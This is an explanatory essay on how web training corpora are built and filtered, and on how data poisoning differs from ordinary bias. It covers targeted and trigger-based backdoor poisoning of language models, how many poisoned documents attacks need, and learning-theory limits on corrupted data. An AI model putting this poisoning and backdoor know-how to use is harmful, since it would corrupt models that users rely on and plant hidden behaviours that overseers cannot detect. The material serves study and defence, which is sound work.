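# Poisoning a large training corpus compared with learning from biased but mostly truthful data

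## What a training corpus contains, and how bias differs from poisoning

A training corpus is the text a language model learns from. For today's chatbots it contains trillions of words, most of them copied from the public web, and nobody has read more than a small fraction of it. Much of that text is biased, and a fair amount is wrong. Some of it may also have been placed or altered on purpose to change how a model behaves, which is called data poisoning. How hard poisoning is, and how it differs from the ordinary unreliability of the web, depends a good deal on how the corpus is assembled.

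### From web page to training text

Models read text in tokens, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes as roughly chunks of words. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This happens trillions of times, and no step checks whether the text is true. If most pages about a town give 1683 as its founding date, the model learns to treat 1683 as the likely continuation, whether or not that date is correct.

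Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, with far less data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data and code along with the models. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A short "midtraining" stage followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage on long documents. In post-training, the model imitated worked examples, learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and was rewarded for good answers, many of which a program could check.

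The text in a training corpus usually comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and offers the archive for free. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive. The nonprofit releases a new crawl about once a month and reports that the one for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. The crawler prioritises addresses near the centre of the web's network of links and obeys site owners' instructions to keep out. It also misses pages that require a login, including much of social media, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out. The archive is therefore biased before anyone filters it, and Paris (2026) notes in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never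 fetched.

Cleaning removes most of the crawled documents. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls and extracted the main text of each page. Rule-based filters then removed blocklisted sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, common spam phrases, and anything not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut repeated passages inside documents and left 9.7 billion. *CuraWeb* (2026) also reports a large reduction for another English corpus built from Common Crawl, where deleting exact copies alone reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

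Deduplication matters for poisoning, because somebody who pastes the same false page onto ten thousand sites may end up with one copy in the corpus. Ten thousand differently worded pages have a better chance. (The protection is also uneven. The builders of one large multilingual corpus, HPLT 3.0, removed near-copies across the whole collection for most languages, but for English, Russian and Chinese only within each crawl, to save computing. A page that stays online for years can therefore recur.)

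The Olmo team's software then sorted the remaining web text into 24 topics and gave each document a quality score. The score came from a classifier trained on examples of good text, mainly plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations. It measures how closely a document resembles that kind of writing, so a false document can score well if it is fluent. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, note that current filters work on whole documents and were not built to detect planted text.

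The last step is mixing. The Olmo team trained many small models on different blends, used their test scores to predict which blend would work best, and drew the final corpus in those proportions. Web pages made up 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. The blend gave science and software far more weight than they have on the web. The team also dropped low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones up to seven times, so a planted page that scored highly would be repeated too.

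### How large the corpora are

*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, a little over half of it English. Oepen and colleagues call it probably the largest generally available multilingual collection, though *UltraX* (2026) gives about the same size for another open web corpus, RedPajama-v2. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a corpus of 24 trillion tokens. Oepen and colleagues also counted 17 trillion tokens in the English part of FineWeb, a widely used corpus from Hugging Face. Collections that avoid copyrighted text are much smaller. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes one of about two trillion tokens.

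Developers may train on only part of the text they have. The Olmo team had a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens and trained on a mix of 5.9 trillion. NVIDIA pretrained its largest Nemotron model on 20 trillion tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Some training text is machine-generated. For the models in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), a data company generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly by rephrasing web pages.

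People can only check samples of a corpus this large. Speakers of 23 languages read randomly chosen documents from HPLT 3.0, an average of 348 per language, and marked those with pornography, leftover menus and truncated passages, unnatural text or the wrong language. They estimated that between 29% and 43% of the English documents contained leftover menus or truncated passages. They did not mark whether the documents were true.

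### Four ways for a date to be wrong

In an invented example, settlers founded the town of Velmouth in 1683. A few thousand web pages give a founding date for the town, and some of those dates are wrong.

A random error is a false statement whose content is unrelated to the errors other sources make. One blogger swaps two digits and types 1638, a genealogist misreads a parish register as 1685, and scanning software turns the 6 into an 8. Because the wrong dates differ from one another, the correct date, 1683, remains the most common.

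Systematic bias is a lean in one direction shared by many sources, whether or not anyone intended it. Velmouth's hotels and tour guides like the town to be old, so they date its founding from a fishing camp that stood on the site around 1610. The wrong dates then cluster around that year, though nobody needed to lie or coordinate. Bias can also come from what is missing. If Velmouth's historians publish behind a login and its hotels do not, a crawler collects only the hotels' date.

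Coordinated falsehood is the same false claim, or one consistent set of false claims, repeated across many documents. Suppose the rival port of Harsby wants to seem older than Velmouth. It pays for three hundred articles that date Velmouth's founding to 1742 and tell the same story about a first mayor and a lost charter. The articles are meant for tourists and journalists, but the crawler collects them too. Coordinated falsehood is usually deliberate, but an error in one reference work that hundreds of sites copy leaves much the same pattern in the corpus.

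The three hundred articles become data poisoning if Harsby publishes them so that chatbots will answer "1742", even if the text is identical, because the target is different. Poisoned text need not be false, since nonsense or a carefully chosen set of true statements can also change a model's behaviour. This makes the boundary of the definition somewhat unclear. On its blog, Common Crawl advises businesses to get their content into training data so that people who ask AI assistants can find them. A firm that does so with accurate pages means to influence models, but few people would call it an attacker.

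Four questions separate these cases reasonably well.

| | Do the errors point the same way? | Did someone intend them? | How much of the corpus do they touch? | Does honest text on the subject contradict them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | No | No | All of it, thinly | Nearly always |
| Systematic bias | Yes | Not necessarily | Possibly a great deal | Sometimes; honest writers may share the lean |
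| Coordinated falsehood | Yes | Usually | Mostly one subject | Yes, if enough other people write about it |
| Data poisoning | Usually, towards the poisoner's goal | Always | Usually very little | Depends on the goal |

The quantity of affected text, shown in the third column, is a poor guide to its effect, though by that measure bias is far worse than poisoning. Three hundred articles about Velmouth are a tiny fraction of billions of documents, far short of whole-corpus contamination, which means corrupting so much of the text that its overall content changes. But Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that large models tolerate a lot of random noise in their training data, while a minuscule amount of adversarial noise can be enough to cause targeted mistakes. Much of the work they summarise concerns models that classify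 things rather than models that write, so the contrast does not necessarily apply to a question about Velmouth. It does explain why the last column matters. Several thousand honest pages contradict Harsby's 1742. If Velmouth were a hamlet with only twelve pages about it, the three hundred articles would be most of what a model read about it.

### What a poisoner might want

NIST, the US standards agency, listed availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning separately in the 2023 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An attacker would use each against a language model for a different goal.

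An attacker may want to make the model worse in general, so that it gets dates, sums and grammar wrong whatever the user asks. Enough scrambled or nonsensical text might do this, but it would have to compete with the entire corpus, because the model learns something about ordinary language from nearly every unpoisoned page.

Harsby has a narrower aim. It wants the model to give a different answer on one subject, and it benefits if the model stays good at everything else, because people believe a chatbot that is usually right. Its planted text competes only with other text about Velmouth, perhaps a few thousand pages, and an attacker can choose a subject with less written about it.

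An attacker's remaining goal is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor might answer "1683" unless the question contains an odd string such as "quillfen 77", and then produce "1742", gibberish, or instructions it would normally refuse to give. Honest text hardly competes with this, because no ordinary page contains "quillfen 77" or teaches the model what should follow it. Tests that leave out the trigger will not reveal the backdoor.

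Not all researchers classify poisoning attacks the same way. Graf and colleagues group them by two broad aims, steering what a model tells its users and degrading the model itself. They include making a model answer certain phrases with nonsense under the second aim, though this is also a backdoor because it depends on the phrase. Whether an attack depends on a trigger seems more useful than its aim for judging how much protection honest text gives.

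### Poison rate and poison count

There are two ways to measure how much poison a corpus contains. The poison rate is poisoned text as a share of all training tokens (some papers use documents instead). The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the corpus. If *n* poisoned documents have an average length of *L* tokens, and the corpus has *T* tokens in total, the rate is

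*r* = *nL* / *T*.

The Olmo 3 pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens in about 3.87 billion documents, or roughly 1,500 tokens per document. Graf and colleagues trained models at poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. In the Olmo mix, the lowest rate would be 59 million tokens, or about 39,000 documents of average length, and the highest would be nearly four million documents. Replacing every word of Wikipedia and Wikibooks would give a rate of 0.04%. A two-sentence poisoned comment under a long, truthful article adds one to the count of poisoned documents, if the whole page is considered poisoned, but adds almost nothing to the poison rate, which is measured in tokens.

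Because corpora keep growing, it matters whether an attack depends on the proportion of poisoned documents or on their number. If an attack works only above a certain proportion, a corpus ten times larger needs ten times as much poison, and collecting more unpoisoned text is a defence. If it needs only a certain number, the extra text doesn't stop it. Earlier research on pretraining mostly assumed an attacker who controls some percentage of the corpus, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred documents could plant a backdoor in models of quite different sizes.

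The poisoning rate is the share of the corpus that is poisoned, while the count is the number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the corpus. Asking whether an attack's success depends on the rate or the count is therefore nearly the same as asking whether a large amount of honest text protects a model. There is no reason to expect the same answer for an attacker who wants to make the model worse, one who wants it to say that Velmouth dates from 1742, and one who wants the phrase "quillfen 77" to trigger a behavior.

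## Why mostly honest text should favour the truth, and where that argument fails

Several thousand honest pages about Velmouth outnumber Harsby's three hundred articles. The usual reason to expect the honest pages to prevail is that people describing the same town tend to agree, while people who make mistakes about it have no shared reason to make the same ones. A model that learns the most common continuation should therefore learn the true one on most subjects.

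### The premises

The argument assumes that writers get their information, directly or indirectly, from the world. Most pages that date Velmouth's founding ultimately rely on a real charter or register. Plenty of text, such as timetables, weather records and laboratory reports, is closer to measurement than to opinion, and its writers rarely gain by making it up. This assumption is fairly safe for everyday facts but weaker for subjects that are harder to check.

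The argument also requires mistakes to be independent, so that they scatter over many wrong answers, as the misread register and the swapped digits did. This is its most important premise, and it fails when a coordinated campaign repeats the same false claim.

The last premise is that a falsehood has to fit many other facts. If settlers founded Velmouth in 1683, then the town held its tercentenary in 1983, and its churchyard may well have a gravestone from 1702. Pages that mention these things support 1683 without stating it, and Harsby's 1742 clashes with all of them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008) that someone who lies about one fact will sometimes have to lie about a connected fact, and then about another. The writer Kevin Kelly applies much the same idea to language models in *AIs Want to Be Honest*. He argues that true facts support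 each other, so every textbook, map and novel that treats London as the capital of England strengthens that fact, which then helps the model to weigh others. Because a falsehood fits badly with the rest, Kelly concludes that models lean towards truth.

Readers of both essays objected. One of Yudkowsky's commenters thought he greatly overstated how hard it is to lie well, and another thought people rarely bother to sort out even blatant lies. A reader of Kelly's replied that geocentrism and racial pseudoscience were also highly coherent. The neuroscientist Romain Brette goes further in *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*. He argues that no scientific corpus is consistent, and that a model trained on contradictory text does not resolve the contradictions but gives one answer or its opposite depending on the prompt. Brette is right that nothing in next-token prediction forces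 a model to settle on a single answer. But contradictory claims are seldom equally common, and if round-Earth pages outnumber flat-Earth pages by a thousand to one, a model asked a neutral question will nearly always answer that the Earth is round.

The consistency premise seems the weakest of the three. A model can answer a question about a founding date without checking it against gravestones, and Harsby's articles include their own supporting story about the first mayor and the lost charter. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that small models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer when the competing errors were random, but showed no preference when the errors followed one coherent false rule.

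### Counting independent sources

The French mathematician Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows how a majority can be more reliable than its individual members when their errors are independent. In the theorem, a group votes on a yes/no question. Each voter has the same probability *p*, above one half, of being right, and whether one voter is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make it more likely that most come up "correct".

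With *p* = 0.6, a single source is right 60% of the time, and a majority of 11 sources is right about 75% of the time. For 101 sources, the chance that at least 51 are right is

Σ (from *k* = 51 to 101) C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*) ≈ 0.98,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* sources out of 101. So a hundred and one mediocre sources make one very good source, as long as they are independent.

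A founding date has many possible wrong values. In *Epistemic democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) extended the theorem to questions with several options, where the most popular answer wins. That answer can still be reliable when each source is wrong more often than right, provided that each is more likely to pick the true answer than any particular false one. If 30% of pages give 1683 and no other date gets above 10%, 1683 wins.

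The theorem also works in reverse. If each source is right only 40% of the time on a yes/no question, 101 of them produce a correct majority about 2% of the time, and adding more sources lowers that chance further. In a later article in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, Goodin points out that a 60–40 split among a large electorate is as consistent with voters who are right 40% of the time as with voters who are right 60% of the time, so we can't tell from the count which case applies.

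### Adding a coordinated block

Now suppose that a share *s* of all sources belongs to a block that repeats one falsehood, while the remaining 1 − *s* are independent and right with probability *p*. On a yes/no question, the expected share for the truth is (1 − *s*)*p*. The falsehood gets the independent sources that are wrong, plus the whole block. It leads when

(1 − *s*)(1 − *p*) + *s* > (1 − *s*)*p*.

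Moving the independent sources to one side gives *s* > (1 − *s*)(2*p* − 1), and solving for *s* gives

*s* > (2*p* − 1) / (2*p*).

| Chance that each independent source is right | Chance that 101 of them give a correct majority | Block must exceed this share of all sources | False pages needed per 100 independent pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 58% | 2% | more than 2 |
| 60% | 98% | 17% | more than 20 |
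| 75% | nearly 100% | 33% | more than 50 |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 44% | more than 80 |

In the 60% row, the 101 sources taken together look almost infallible, yet 21 coordinated fakes are enough to tip the expected majority. A set of sources can therefore be well protected against random error and still be vulnerable to people who agree in advance on what to write.

The table also shows how bias helps a poisoner. Lowering the independent sources' accuracy from 90% to 60% cuts the number of false pages needed from 80 per hundred sources to 20. If bias pushes accuracy below 50%, the falsehood outnumbers the truth even without an attacker.

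When a question has many possible answers, the number of pages an attacker needs depends on which falsehood they pick. Let *M* be the number of independent pages on a subject, *t* the share that give the true answer, and *w* the share that already give the attacker's answer. To make that answer the most common, the attacker must add more than (*t* − *w*)*M* pages. (On a yes/no question *w* is 1 − *t*, which gives the earlier result.) Suppose 3,000 pages date Velmouth's founding, of which 55% say 1683, 35% repeat the hotels' 1610, and the rest give various other dates. Harsby would need about 1,650 articles to make 1742 the most common answer, because almost nobody gives that date by accident, and it has 300. The hotels could make 1610 the most common with just over 600.

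If models answered by counting, the amount of poison needed would therefore grow with the amount of honest text on the subject, not with the size of the whole corpus. Harsby's 1,650 articles would be about one in every 2.3 million documents in the Olmo 3 mix, which has 3.87 billion.

The threshold is a rough guide because filters drop some pages, the mixing step repeats others, and a model may give some kinds of text more weight. Still, *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) found that over 55% of answers flipped when half or more of the text about a fact in continued training was false. The calculation also assumes an attacker who only repeats a claim, whereas learning theory considers adversaries who put each bad example where it does the most harm.

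### Chess players who outplay their teachers

The majority vote happens when a model answers, not when it is trained. A model that has learned from 60 pages saying yes and 40 saying no should give "yes" a probability of about 60%. If "yes" is correct and the software draws its answer at random in those proportions, the model will be wrong about 40% of the time, as its sources are. Developers usually control this with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the software uses the learned probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely answer. By the standard formula, a 60–40 split becomes about 98–2 at a temperature of 0.1.

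In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used this to show that a model can outperform everyone it learned from. They trained models with 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict the next character in records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The models were never given a board or the rules. Each learned only from games by players rated no higher than a set limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The team then had each model play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500.

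Weak players often find decent moves and then blunder, but their blunders differ. Averaged over many players, the good move keeps the most probability because the blunders are spread across many moves. For the model with the 1000 limit, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions.

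A model can outperform the experts it learns from only under strict conditions. Zhang and colleagues proved that if every expert is equally likely to have labelled any given example, a model at temperature 1 can never beat the best expert. In the same setting, they proved that low temperature helps when a single expert makes mistakes uniformly at random, or when each of several experts is good at one kind of problem and guesses at random on the others. Neither of these two proofs would hold if the experts shared mistakes. The model with the 1500 limit did not surpass its players, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because those players' moves were less varied. They write that a 1000-rated player may be a noisy version of a 1500-rated one, but that the same is not true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players.

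They describe the effect as only the removal of errors, with no sign of new kinds of reasoning. In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill denoising and distinguish it from two other ways a model can surpass its sources, skill selection and skill generalization. They used simulated experts to write training data from a network of facts, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data helped a model surpass those experts. By 2026 few people doubt that models can outdo most of the people who wrote their training text. The chess result still illustrates clearly when averaging works. If the players had blundered in the same way, the model would have learned to blunder too.

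### Sources that share a cause

Web pages about a subject are rarely independent. Two bloggers who have never heard of each other may have read the same encyclopedia article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people who do not influence each other can still make correlated judgments, because they share evidence, concepts or methods. If the shared evidence is misleading, they make the same mistakes.

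Suppose the shared evidence points the right way on 70% of yes/no questions, where each source is right with probability 0.75, and misleads on the other 30%, where each source is right with probability 0.25. On average a source is still right 60% of the time. But the majority of 101 sources is right on only about 70% of the questions, instead of the 98% expected if their errors were independent, and a million more sources would not help. The encyclopedia says that the group "cannot beat the facts" when summing up the general theorem behind this result.

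Copying has a similar effect. The encyclopedia describes a 1989 model by Boland and colleagues in which everyone copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise decides alone. Suppose the leader and 100 other sources are each right 60% of the time when deciding alone, and each of the others copies the leader 30% of the time. When the leader is wrong, about 30% of the sources repeat the error, well above the threshold of 17%, and the majority is nearly always wrong too. The majority is therefore right about 62% of the time overall, hardly better than the leader alone.

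Copying is not always harmful, since a good reference work spreads more truths than errors, but it makes the number of pages overstate how much independent evidence they contain. If ten bloggers paraphrase one encyclopedia article, their posts will probably survive deduplication and look like ten independent sources. News outlets controlled by one government also share a bias, which comes from government policy.

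### Myths, thin subjects, opinions and triggers

When a myth is popular, most people who mention the subject may be wrong. If so, *p* is below one half and the jury theorem favours the myth. *Truthful AI* (2021) described language modelling as producing systems that are only "somewhat" truthful by default. GPT-3, then a leading model, was trained to imitate what people write, and because it did this well, it was liable to repeat falsehoods that people find plausible. Larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, note that a 2022 follow-up by Wei and colleagues found truthfulness rising again beyond a certain size. Models can therefore become more truthful even where a myth is common, though simple counting doesn't explain the recovery.

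Subjects with little text are easier to corrupt because *M* is small. If nine of a hamlet's twelve pages give the right founding date and the other three each give a different wrong one, ten false articles that agree with each other outnumber the correct pages. Luck also matters more when there are few sources. Five independent sources that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority only 68% of the time. If nobody else has written about a subject, nothing contradicts a single false page. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by Schneier, quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with its author in first place. Leading chatbots were repeating it within a day. That is too fast for pretraining, so the chatbots had probably found the page through retrieval, by looking it up when somebody asked. A training corpus taken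 from the web would also lack pages that contradict the ranking.

With opinions and values, the difficulty is what "right" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that jury theorems apply only where some fact makes an answer correct. Judgments of taste may have no such fact, philosophers dispute whether moral judgments do, and many political questions are ambiguous. If people ask who would be the best president, they may mean the one who would do most for the public good or the one who would best satisfy voters' preferences. Where there is no correct answer, *p* has no meaning. Text still leans one way or the other, but the lean reflects who writes and publishes. A campaign then has only to overcome the gap between the camps, and if 3,000 pages split 51–49 on whether Velmouth is prettier than Harsby, about 60 more pages would close it. (A model may also report that people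 disagree, as Kelly observes, which a count of pages does not capture.)

A backdoor has no honest text to outnumber. The AI developer Anthropic gives the example of a trigger phrase that makes a model leak sensitive data. Here *M* is zero, and the amount of poison needed depends on how much repetition the model needs to learn the association. This makes it much less surprising that a few hundred documents sufficed for Souly and colleagues.

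### Knowing the truth and saying it

The calculations so far treat a model as a tally of its sources, but a model can do better if it also learns which sources tend to be right. Joshi and colleagues propose that reliable writers resemble one another, in style and in the facts they agree on, and that a model learns to recognise this group, which they call a truthful persona. The model then continues a prompt truthfully if it reads like that group's writing, but continues it like a conspiracy forum if it reads like one. This explains the behaviour Brette complains of, and it implies that a model may have learned the truth and still produce false statements.

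Their evidence comes partly from Alpaca, an early chatbot. They trained it further on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. The share of its answers rated truthful rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Training on false answers cut the automatic score to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia did not help. Since the training questions covered different facts from the test questions, the extra training probably affected the model's choice of answers more than its store of facts. Some of the gain may come only from learning to answer "no", which is often right in TruthfulQA.

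A second experiment trained small models from scratch on arithmetic equations written by invented "agents". Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. Some agents nearly always used the true meanings, and others nearly always used the false ones. The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to recover answers before the model gave them. Whichever kind of agent the model was imitating, the probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time. They recovered an unrelated control answer less than half the time. The model apparently computed both answers and then gave the one that fit the agent.

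This failed when the truthful agents had nothing in common. If each agent was truthful about different operators, the training data included every true meaning but no group of reliable agents for the model to recognise, and the model could not determine which answer to give for a new combination. The experiment also made the task easier by labelling each equation with its agent, whereas a model trained on web text must infer the author from the text.

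A model may also be honest but wrong. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* imagines "LatGPT", a model from 1543 trained on vast amounts of church text, and a user who asks whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. A dishonest LatGPT thinks Copernicus is probably right but denies it because the user is a clergyman. An honest one denies it because it believes the Pope. A truth-seeking one reasons that astronomical observations are a better guide than the Pope and says that Copernicus might be right, depending on how well his theory predicts new observations. Training a model to be more honest would correct only the first failure, since the second model already says what it believes.

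According to the persona account, a model that has learned to recognise reliable writers may discount a thousand crude spam pages, so that the truth survives even where it is outnumbered. By the same logic, Harsby would do better to have its articles written in the style of a local history journal.

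## What learning theory says about corrupted data

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a program can learn rules from examples. Most of its theorems concern learners much simpler than a language model, such as programs that sort things into two classes. They still explain why a learner can succeed despite a huge number of random mistakes in its data but fail because of a few deliberate ones.

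### Random mistakes in the labels

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagine a customs official who wants to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, the official searches every traveller, records who was smuggling, and then chooses a rule based on visible features such as hairstyle and nervousness. Some records are wrong because a search missed a hidden stash or somebody slipped contraband into an innocent person's bag. Angluin and Laird proved that if each record is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the official can still find an approximately correct rule for any η below one half by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest records.

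To see why, take a rule that is wrong about a share *d* of travellers. It disagrees with a record if the rule is wrong and the record right, or the other way round. The expected rate of disagreement is therefore

*d*(1 − η) + (1 − *d*)η = η + *d*(1 − 2η).

The correct rule disagrees with a share η of the records. A rule with error ε disagrees with a share that is larger by ε(1 − 2η). Noise narrows this gap but does not close it until η reaches one half, when the records are no better than coin tosses.

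The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap's size, so noise multiplies that number by 1/(1 − 2η)². The multiplier is 4 at η = 0.25, 25 at η = 0.4, and 2,500 at η = 0.49. If the official is choosing among 1,000 rules, accepts an error of 20% and wants to be 98% sure of achieving it, about 580 examples are enough without noise. At η = 0.4, the same bound gives about 14,400.

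This only works for a learner that relies on large samples. A textbook chapter, *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, describes a standard method that permanently deletes a condition from its rule after a single contradicting example, so one wrong label can ruin the rule. Training a language model is closer to learning from large samples, since each passage usually changes the model only slightly.

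### Deliberate mistakes

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), let an adversary supply a share *r* of the examples. The adversary has unlimited computing power, knows the true rule and the learner's internal state, and can invent examples that would never occur naturally. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can then guarantee an error of at most ε unless

*r* < ε / (1 + ε).

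To keep error to 1%, the corrupted share of the data must stay below 0.99%, and to keep it to 10%, the share must stay below about 9.1%. More data or computing power does not raise these limits.

A simplified version of their proof uses two rules that agree about everyone except travellers with violin cases, who are 1% of the total. One rule treats them all as smugglers and the other treats them as innocent. Suppose they are smugglers. Of 10,000 honest records, 100 concern violin cases, and the adversary adds 100 invented records of innocent people with violin cases. The official now has 100 records supporting each rule. If these travellers had been innocent, an adversary could have produced the same file by inventing 100 smugglers. No method can tell the two situations apart, so in one of them the official will be wrong about every violin case, which is 1% of travellers. The adversary needed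 to invent 100 of the 10,100 records, or 0.99%.

Random noise at η = 0.4 would corrupt about 4,000 of the 10,000 honest records, forty times as many. But only about 40 of those would concern violin cases, and the other 60 records about violin cases would still be correct. Random noise leaves most records on every subject correct, while an adversary can use the whole budget on one subject, as Harsby does with Velmouth's founding date.

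The limit is fairly tight. Kearns and Li also showed that, for the finite sets of rules they studied, a learner with enough data can achieve an error of ε if *r* is below ε/4. In the worst case, corrupting 0.1% of the data therefore causes an overall error of between about 0.1% and 0.4%. A learner that may answer partly at random can tolerate more corruption. For one class of problems, *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a strategy that tolerates a rate of nearly 2ε/(1 + 2ε), about twice the limit.

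Learners that see only one kind of example tolerate much less corruption. Suppose the official sees only records of smugglers, and the rule is a list of features that every smuggler has. With *n* possible features and an error of ε, the corrupted share must be below ε/(*n* − 1). For 101 features and an error of 1%, that is 0.01%. A training corpus is similar in that it contains few texts marked as examples of what not to write, but the comparison is loose because a model that predicts tokens isn't choosing a yes/no rule.

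### One outlier, a mean and a median

An adversary who can see the honest data and the learner's internal state is stronger than most real attackers. Somebody who publishes pages in the hope that a crawler will find them has to decide what to write without seeing the finished corpus. An older model, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, fits this case better. In it the data come from the mixture

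(1 − *r*)*P* + *rQ*,

where *P* is the distribution of honest data and *Q* can be any other distribution.

How much harm *Q* does depends on what the learner computes. Suppose five guidebooks give the length of Velmouth's pier as 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 metres. The mean and the median are both 100. If the last guidebook misprints its figure as 10,200, the mean rises to about 2,120 metres, but the median stays at 100.

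If a share *r* of a large number of guidebooks give absurdly high figures, the median rises to percentile 50/(1 − *r*) of the honest values. That is the 50.5th percentile when *r* is 1% and the 55.6th when *r* is 10%. The median reaches the highest honest value only when half the guidebooks are corrupt. By contrast, a contaminator can raise the mean as far as they like, because it equals μ + *r*(*q* − μ), where μ is the average of the honest figures and *q* is the average of the corrupt ones, which the contaminator chooses.

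A language model that learns a founding date is less vulnerable to extreme values than the mean is, because it learns how often each date follows a phrase. A page that dates Velmouth to the year 10,200 has about as much influence as a page that dates it to 1684. An attacker therefore gains nothing by choosing a more absurd date and has to supply more pages.

### When most of the data is corrupt

A median fails once more than half the data is bad. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, asked what a learner can still do beyond that point. The learner can't give one reliable answer. If half the guidebooks put the pier at around 100 metres and half at around 300, with the same scatter in each group, a learner can't tell from the figures which half to trust.

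The learner can, however, return a short list of answers with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning. Corrupt data that resemble the honest data barely change the answer, while corrupt data that differ from them a lot form a separate cluster, which gets its own place on the list. If a tenth of the data is honest, the true answer has a cluster containing at least a tenth of the data, and there is room for only about ten separate clusters of that size. (The honest data must be reasonably well behaved for this to work. If they are scattered everywhere, they form no cluster.)

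A small amount of checked data, such as a single measurement of the pier, can then identify the right answer on the list. Charikar and colleagues expect about log *m* verified examples to be enough to choose among *m* candidates, since each check can rule out a good part of the list.

The early lists were not very accurate. For bell-shaped data in many dimensions, known methods could be wrong by more than the natural spread of the honest data. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that a longer list can contain an answer as close to the truth as one likes. If a share α of the data is honest and the allowed error is ε, the length of the list is

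exp(*O*(log²(1/α) / ε²)),

and no method can do much better. This length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, which is the surprising part. It can still be enormous. With a quarter of the data honest and an allowed error of a tenth of the natural spread, the exponent is about 190 before the unknown constant. The theorem shows that the information survives in the data more than it offers a practical way to extract it.

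Language models do something roughly similar, but without any guarantee. The probabilities a model assigns to competing dates are a kind of list, and post-training can supply the checked answers. The TruthfulQA experiment by Joshi and colleagues suggests that a little trusted data can help a model choose between competing answers. But checked examples will not settle Velmouth's founding date unless they concern Velmouth, or at least indicate which sources are reliable.

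### How general damage grows with the poison rate

The theorems so far give worst cases. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, instead measured how much worse a poisoned language model becomes at predicting ordinary text. They trained five models, with 135 million, 388 million, 490 million, 774 million and 1.29 billion parameters, on between 8.7 billion and 39.9 billion tokens. For each poisoned model they trained a clean one with the same architecture, number of tokens and training schedule.

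The poison consisted of invented chats in which the user's message contained an unusual character repeated ten times. In one set of runs, the answer was random characters, and in the other it was a French translation of the start of an English document. A script inserted these chats at random places in the clean text until they made up the chosen share of tokens. The team used higher poison rates than researchers who plant triggers usually do, because it was studying general damage.

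Every 500 training steps, the team tested the models on clean text that they had not been trained on. It measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The damage is

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1,

and Δ = 0.05 means that perplexity is 5% higher.

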